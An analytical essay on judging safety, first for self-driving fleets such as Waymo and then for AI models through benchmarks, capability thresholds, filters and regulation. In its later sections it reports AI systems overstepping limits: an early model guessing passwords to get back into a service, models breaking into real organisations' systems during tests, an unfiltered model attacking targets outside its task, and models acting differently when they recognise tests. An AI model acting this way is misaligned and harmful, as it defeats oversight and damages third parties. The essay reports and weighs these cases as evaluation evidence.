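Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. American roads later became more dangerous, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 for 2022.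 At that rate the requirement falls to 224 million miles, because it is easier to prove that a fleet is safer than human drivers when their death rate is higher.

The table shows how the answer changes with the confidence required, and with a single death, at RAND's rate of 1.09.

| Confidence required | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 148 million | 275 million |
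| 95% | 275 million | 435 million |
| 99% | 422 million | 609 million |

Researchers can count the miles and the deaths, but how much evidence they should require depends on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous fleet or delay a good one, as the argument from inductive risk predicts. Using those counts to judge safety also assumes that the fleet's death rate stays constant. Companies update their software often, so engineers have to judge whether last year's miles are still good evidence about this year's car.

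Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting a more common kind of crash. In the cities where the American company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone. By the same rule, a fleet would need only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better. But this measure partly uses serious injuries as a surrogate for deaths, and a fleet could in principle have few serious crashes but an unusually high share of fatal ones.

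### Waymo's record

Waymo's own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, carried out the most recent peer-reviewed comparison of its vehicles with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. The Department for Transport cites their finding of 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

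Waymo has since published figures covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They imply about 3 crashes that caused a death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. The next table shows crashes that caused any injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
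| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the figures for human drivers are partly estimates. Waymo has to report nearly every injury, while people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the company's researchers raised the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

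The choice of benchmark makes little difference to Waymo's results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. If careful and competent drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo's 95% reduction would still be a 90% reduction against that stricter benchmark.

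Waymo called its data "unequivocal" in September 2026. That is fair for injuries on the city streets it has covered, but less so for deaths. The company has driven almost the distance in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been in some. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. The main published results also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't establish a death rate.

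The results may not apply elsewhere, either. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the data come only from urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, and on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered a construction zone, and another had tried to get past a rolling police blockade, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country. It had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over a fault that could lead them into closed construction zones, as LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports.

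California's decision is compatible with Waymo's statistics. The department was judging particular behaviour on roads that the statistics don't cover, and officials don't need to wait for a death before deciding that a car that drives into roadworks poses an unreasonable risk. But they had to decide how many such incidents were too many, and they couldn't work that out from the average number of injuries on city streets.

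### Who bears the remaining harm

Even a reliable average doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 70 of them in cars and 30 among pedestrians. A self-driving fleet replaces the cars, and deaths change to 30 in cars and 45 among pedestrians. Total deaths have fallen by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half. As with Möller's roadside cables, the numbers don't show whether the change is fair to pedestrians.

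The fleet would satisfy the British Act's requirement that roads become safer overall. Under the sixth draft principle, vehicles should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Somebody would have to decide whether 15 more deaths among pedestrians were disproportionate to 40 fewer in cars. The department also says in the same document that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule the fleet out. The two statements set different standards, and Parliament should know which one it is approving.

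Lawyers who responded to the consultation wanted firmer wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne suggested requiring vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than to "seek" to minimise it, as in the draft. They also thought that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounded weaker than driving carefully and competently.

In Waymo's record so far, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all had far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, so there is no sign that harm has shifted onto pedestrians. People who disagree about how much each group matters can therefore agree that the cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they have driven, though they may still disagree about whether the cars are safe enough.

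Defenders of the factual view can reply that a published standard lets people check a verdict even if they reject the standard. A cycling campaigner might think no company should run robotaxis while they injure any cyclists. She can still confirm that Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65, and she can use those 9 crashes to argue for her own standard. Waymo lets researchers download a list of the crash reports it used, though they must rely on the company for the mileage.

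This reply is strong when the standard is a number, as with the average driver or the airliner's billion hours. It is weaker for the British principles, whose standard is "timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. Two inspectors could watch the same video of a car braking for a child and disagree about whether it braked soon enough, and the principle wouldn't settle which of them was right. Even techUK, which supports using behaviours instead of numerical targets, has asked for more guidance. The British agencies that test drivers and approve vehicles have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for self-driving cars. If they published each car's marks, critics could check how the examiners had scored every fault and argue separately about which faults ought to fail a car.

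## Judging AI models safe

A regulator can compare a self-driving fleet with human drivers because both have crash records. An AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and operate a computer. AI models have no comparable record for the harms their developers fear most, since, as far as anyone knows, nobody has used one to start an epidemic. They also have no single use. The FDA can find a sleeping pill safe for adults with insomnia, but the same AI model may tutor a child, check a hospital's bills and search a bank's software for flaws.

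To judge whether a model is safe, developers choose which harms to look for, build tests, set thresholds and account for safeguards. Then they weigh the remaining risk against the model's benefits and against what rival companies will release anyway. Each step involves a value judgment, though most also include something that can be measured.

### Choosing the harms

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The company deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model's bad medical advice killed 300 people, that would fall below the threshold, though OpenAI has other rules for such cases.

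Researchers also focus on different harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and with harms that AI already causes, while the safety papers dealt more with dangers that future capabilities might bring. An AI model used to classify the papers labelled 95.4% of them as not seriously engaging with the other field.

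This is evidence of different priorities, but weaker evidence of disagreement. A heart surgeon who never cites a paper on cancer need not think cancer is unimportant. The two fields also shared many concerns, including transparency and weak regulation. But a developer with a limited testing budget has to prioritize some harms, and no test can determine which ones should come first.

### What a safety score leaves out

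Developers often test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. A typical safety benchmark counts how many of several hundred harmful requests the model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against the practices of safety engineers. They recorded which risks each benchmark covered, how it quantified them and how its score was connected to real-world harm.

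They classed 170 of the benchmarks (81%) as testing only for known risks with prepared examples. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger a familiar kind of failure, and two looked for unforeseen failures. Most of the benchmarks (166) relied mainly on a pass rate, which counts an insult and a recipe for a bomb equally, as one failure each. Only 36 graded harms by severity, and 14 of those justified their grades with earlier research, industry standards or company policies.

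Testing for known risks is reasonable, and car regulators do it when they crash every new model into much the same barrier. But a good score isn't evidence about risks the benchmark doesn't cover, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks described what those risks were.

To bring refusal rates closer to real risk, Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column applies their formula.

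| Type of request | Share of all requests | Share refused | Harmful requests answered per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1 |
| Hate and abuse | 0.14% | 95.1% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 901 |

The paper's own figures for the bottom two rows, equivalent to about 1,150 and 120, do not follow from its inputs. With the corrected figures, the model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but answered about six times as many sexual requests.

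This improves on a refusal rate alone, and anyone who accepts the inputs must accept the result. But it doesn't show which row is most worrying. One answer that helps someone self-harm may be worse than 901 pieces of erotica, and whoever adds the rows together must first judge whether it is.

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks are normative, while ordinary benchmarks describe what a model can do. They point out that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, an early model that wrote barely coherent text, but may be less safe because it could help with a weapon. The contrast is slightly overdrawn, because counting how often a model helps with weapons takes no value judgment, even though deciding that such help is harmful does.

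### Safe for which user

A benchmark also rests on assumptions about the person asking. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much these assumptions matter for health and financial advice. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions based on Reddit posts. Professionals in health care and finance invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be deep in debt, chronically ill and without friends to help.

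Another AI model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. It rated each answer twice, once without the user's profile and once with it.

| What the judge knew | Typical rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5 (safe) |
| User of low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| User of medium vulnerability | About 5 for finance, 4 for health |
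| User of high vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

In a second study, the researchers tested whether vulnerable users would get better advice if they described their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose the facts either by asking professionals what mattered most for safety or by asking regular users of AI what they would probably mention. Neither kind of addition fully closed the gap.

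The exact ratings deserve little weight, because the researchers had not formally checked the judge against human experts, and a different judge or scale might have given other numbers. The direction of the result is more convincing, because it appeared for all three models in both subjects, and because a strict diet could plausibly suit most people but endanger someone with an eating disorder.

An average can hide low ratings for a minority of users. If nine users in ten get answers rated 5.5 and the tenth gets answers rated 3, the mean is 5.25, which still counts as "safe". A developer could instead require a rating of at least 5 for every group, and this model would fail. Both standards can use the same ratings, so choosing between them is a value judgment about how much the tenth user matters, like the one about motorcyclists and roadside cables.

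### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, shows how a developer uses thresholds. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The table gives the results of three automated tests for CB-1.

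| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's mark for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.802 and 0.872 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | Succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

The scores are measurements, but Anthropic chose the marks. If it had set the first mark at 0.81 instead of 0.80, Opus 5 would have missed it on one task. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, and it treats Opus 5 as if it had. This illustrates the argument from inductive risk, since the company thinks leaving out needed protections is worse than adding unnecessary ones.

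On Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic offers only to approved users. Anthropic also relied on a trial in which it asked both models to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins in 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 could not replace scarce experts. The failures are informative, but there were only three runs, and Anthropic tested an early version of Opus 5.

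A developer whose model reaches a threshold can still release it but must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so the verdict applies to the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products are the same model. Anthropic offers it to everyone as Fable, with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and to approved users as Mythos, with looser filters.

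Such a verdict depends on whether the filters are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and that the company disclosed it in August 2026. This doesn't show that any of the contractors sought or received help with a weapon. But anyone who judged the risk on the assumption that the filters covered all use was mistaken about a matter of fact.

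Filters also block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would block some harmless cybersecurity work. It decided, though, to let every user of both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, because programmers need to find them before criminals do. Anthropic could measure how often a filter blocks honest programmers and how often it misses an attack, but to choose a setting it also had to judge how bad each error was relative to the other.

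### What rivals will do

Developers also consider their competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

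Part of this reasoning is factual. A new model may add little danger if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, but it may add a lot if it is better at one stage of an attack or its filters are easier to evade. Researchers can test for such differences.

Whether a small addition to an existing danger is acceptable is a value judgment. Every company can argue that its own model adds only a little, so all of them may release models that each would have held back if it were the only developer. A drug company can't normally get a harmful pill approved by predicting that a competitor will sell one just as harmful. The FDA can keep both pills off the market, while an AI developer usually controls only its own product.

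### From "very low" to "low"

Besides testing for misuse, Anthropic rates the risk that a model will itself act against its developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. In July 2026 it rated this risk "very low" for Opus 5, but higher than for its models from before that spring.

Anthropic ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, tested whether Opus 5 could carry out secret tasks without being noticed, and monitored its own staff's use of the model. The model tried to get around a restriction or enter a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. An early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and did not regard occasional acts of this kind as a significant risk.

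A rate below 0.01% could still mean nearly 100 such attempts in a million responses. To call the resulting risk very low, Anthropic had to judge what these attempts indicated about rarer and worse behaviour. That judgment is mostly factual, but difficult. Opus 5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and may have behaved better as a result. Anthropic thought this probably hadn't changed its conclusions, partly because it had also used realistic tests based on its own software.

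Anthropic also based the rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and seemed no worse behaved. This comparison saves work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one.

Anthropic soon revised its view. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but stressed that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout.

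In a report of 14 August, the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It repeated that rating on 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents, and later that month for Claude Opus 5.5.

The revision supports the factual view in one respect, because the rating changed when the evidence did and Anthropic announced no change of standard. It also fits Möller's claim that safety depends partly on how much people know. But the company gives the rating in words, without a probability, so outsiders can't tell how much the risk rose. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier system card's summary, which had said "low" where the main text said "very low". Someone who read only the summary could not have spotted the error from the evidence, because nothing published defined the boundary between the two phrases.

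Anthropic wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and gave the rating. It describes the policy as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's list of changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, has been able since April to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes the ratings easier to challenge, but it doesn't give the public a say in how much risk counts as low.

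### A threshold that stopped working

Anthropic worries that if a model could do the work of the company's own scientists, AI might improve faster than anyone could control. Under its rules on AI research, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up progress. The company has been looking for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

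Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly replace a scientist. Opus 5 beat the top human scores on all but two of them, and the company now says the tasks no longer provide evidence that its models are below the threshold. It relies most on its staff's experience that Opus 5 is not close to replacing them. It also uses measures of its research pace, which it publishes only in part for competitive reasons.

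The verdict may well be right. A model can write fast code and still choose foolish experiments, and the people who work with it every day are well placed to notice. But impressions and figures that outsiders mostly can't check have replaced a public test that anyone could. The public now has to take the answer on trust, even though the threshold is still stated and whether Opus 5 has crossed it is still largely a question of fact.

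### Releasing one model and withholding another

OpenAI's framework grades models by what they could do without safeguards. In the 2025 version, a model can reach "Critical" in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

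The two decisions are consistent because "Critical" described the model's abilities, while the release reflected OpenAI's judgment that its restrictions were sufficient. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use all the model's cyber functions.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra went outside its task and attacked targets through their software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These figures are strong evidence about the unfiltered model, but they don't show how often the public version would do the same. They also don't show how rare such attacks must be before a release is acceptable. OpenAI wrote that standard and decided that Astra met it.

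OpenAI reached the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such tests can measure how often a model oversteps its instructions, but someone has to decide what counts as reliable. A model that stays within bounds in 999 of 1,000 tasks would, at that rate, overstep about 1,000 times in a million.

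OpenAI's decision against a release is some evidence that companies don't always set their standards just low enough to permit one. OpenAI presumably gave up revenue, and its customers gave up a more capable model. But outsiders can check little in a press report about internal tests, and a single refusal doesn't show that the company would make the same choice if a rival were about to overtake it.

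### "Acceptable" in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes the value judgment explicit. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce the risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, but the Act sets no general figure for an acceptable risk. The developer usually makes the first judgment, which a regulator can later challenge. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review.

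General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. The code names four risks that they must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
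- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must write down and justify its criteria for accepting each risk. These are normally measurable tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The code therefore comes closer than the Act to stating a standard. If a developer has written "we will not release a model above tier 3 without these protections", officials can check whether it has kept to that. However, two companies could define tier 3 differently and both comply. Anthropic uses its own compliance framework to meet the European code and a Californian law, so a standard that began as a company's voluntary policy can acquire some legal force.

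This is better than letting a manufacturer define a safe sleeping pill in private, because the AI developer has to justify its definition to officials. But European legislators have decided that somebody must accept the risk, and they let the company propose how much risk to accept.

### One trial and two burdens of proof

Even an agreed threshold wouldn't settle who has the burden of proof. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resemble making a virus. The group without AI could still use the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

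Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few, the data are compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The researchers learned more from a statistical model, fitted afterwards, that combined the separate tasks. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

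Suppose everyone agrees that AI help is dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success in a task. If critics have to prove the danger, they have failed, because the interval includes many values below 2, and even 1, which would mean no help at all. If the developer has to prove that the danger is absent, it has failed too, because the interval extends above 2. The same result is therefore reassuring when the burden of proof is on critics, but not when it is on the developer.

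A less rigid approach would use probabilities. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled success. By the decision rule for approving drugs, releasing the model is reasonable only if a wrongful release would be less than about 6.7 times as bad as wrongly withholding it (0.87/0.13). That condition would surely hold if the model helped with homework, but most people would say a wrongful release was far worse than that if it helped with a pandemic virus.

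The choice of outcome also matters. If a procedure has three tasks and AI makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the whole procedure becomes 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely to succeed. A modest improvement on each task could therefore greatly increase someone's chance of building a weapon. The trial found no such increase in completed sequences, but it was too small to rule one out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

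Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims a model is safe. He says the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse, and that people should examine the claim as though it were false. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still be unacceptable because of the other 0.1%. His eight principles include independent checks and a structured account of what remains uncertain.

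In a pilot study, Navaie looked for such practices in ten papers on making AI behave as intended. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers himself, and because the sample was small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The result is still poor for a field whose claims companies may rely on when they release a model.

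Navaie's principle applies Rudner's comparison of drugs and belt buckles to AI. The principle is right, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Navaie cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours only as an analogy, because AI researchers lack the accident records and well-defined failures that would give such a number a clear meaning. He also accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything people may ask of a general-purpose model, and his code does not certify any system as safe.

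Another problem is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. Opus 5, a year newer, did far better than experts on the virology questions with images. This makes the trial weak evidence that a 2026 model is harmless, though it doesn't prove that Opus 5 would help novices more, since some mid-2025 models had already beaten the experts on the same questions. Anthropic ran no trial with human participants for Opus 5, on the grounds that it was no more capable than Mythos 5. People can keep citing the old result if they demand proof of danger, but if they demand proof of safety, they have to ask for a new trial with each generation of models.

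### How much agreement there is

Despite these disputes, people who want to make AI safety largely a matter of measurement have some agreement to build on. Anthropic, OpenAI and the European code all single out help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and hardly anyone thinks such help is harmless. A public body could turn this agreement into thresholds. For example, it might require that a model raise novices' success in a laboratory by no more than half, as measured in a trial of a stated size run by an independent group. Developers and critics could then agree on which models had passed, even if they disagreed about whether half was too much.

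Such a rule would remove much of the discretion companies now have. It would also be expensive, and the body would have to update it often, as Anthropic's outdated research tasks show. But aviation's limits on failures are partly arbitrary too, and they are still useful because everyone has to meet them.

People agree much less about harms short of the worst catastrophes. They disagree about how to compare a biased answer with a dangerous one, how far to protect a vulnerable user at the expense of others, and how much a programmer's convenience is worth. An AI model's benefits are also harder to weigh than a drug's. A regulator judging a sleeping pill can weigh nine minutes of sleep against two falls. A single AI model may help one person find a tumour and another cheat in an exam, and no trial combines these effects into one measure.

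Simply calling an AI model "safe" is therefore less informative than calling a drug with an approved use "safe". A hospital that wants Opus 5 to answer patients' questions learns almost nothing from the rating "very low", which is about the risk of catastrophes. It would learn more from a finding such as "doctors judged six answers dangerous in 1,000 test conversations with frail patients", and could then decide whether six was few enough.
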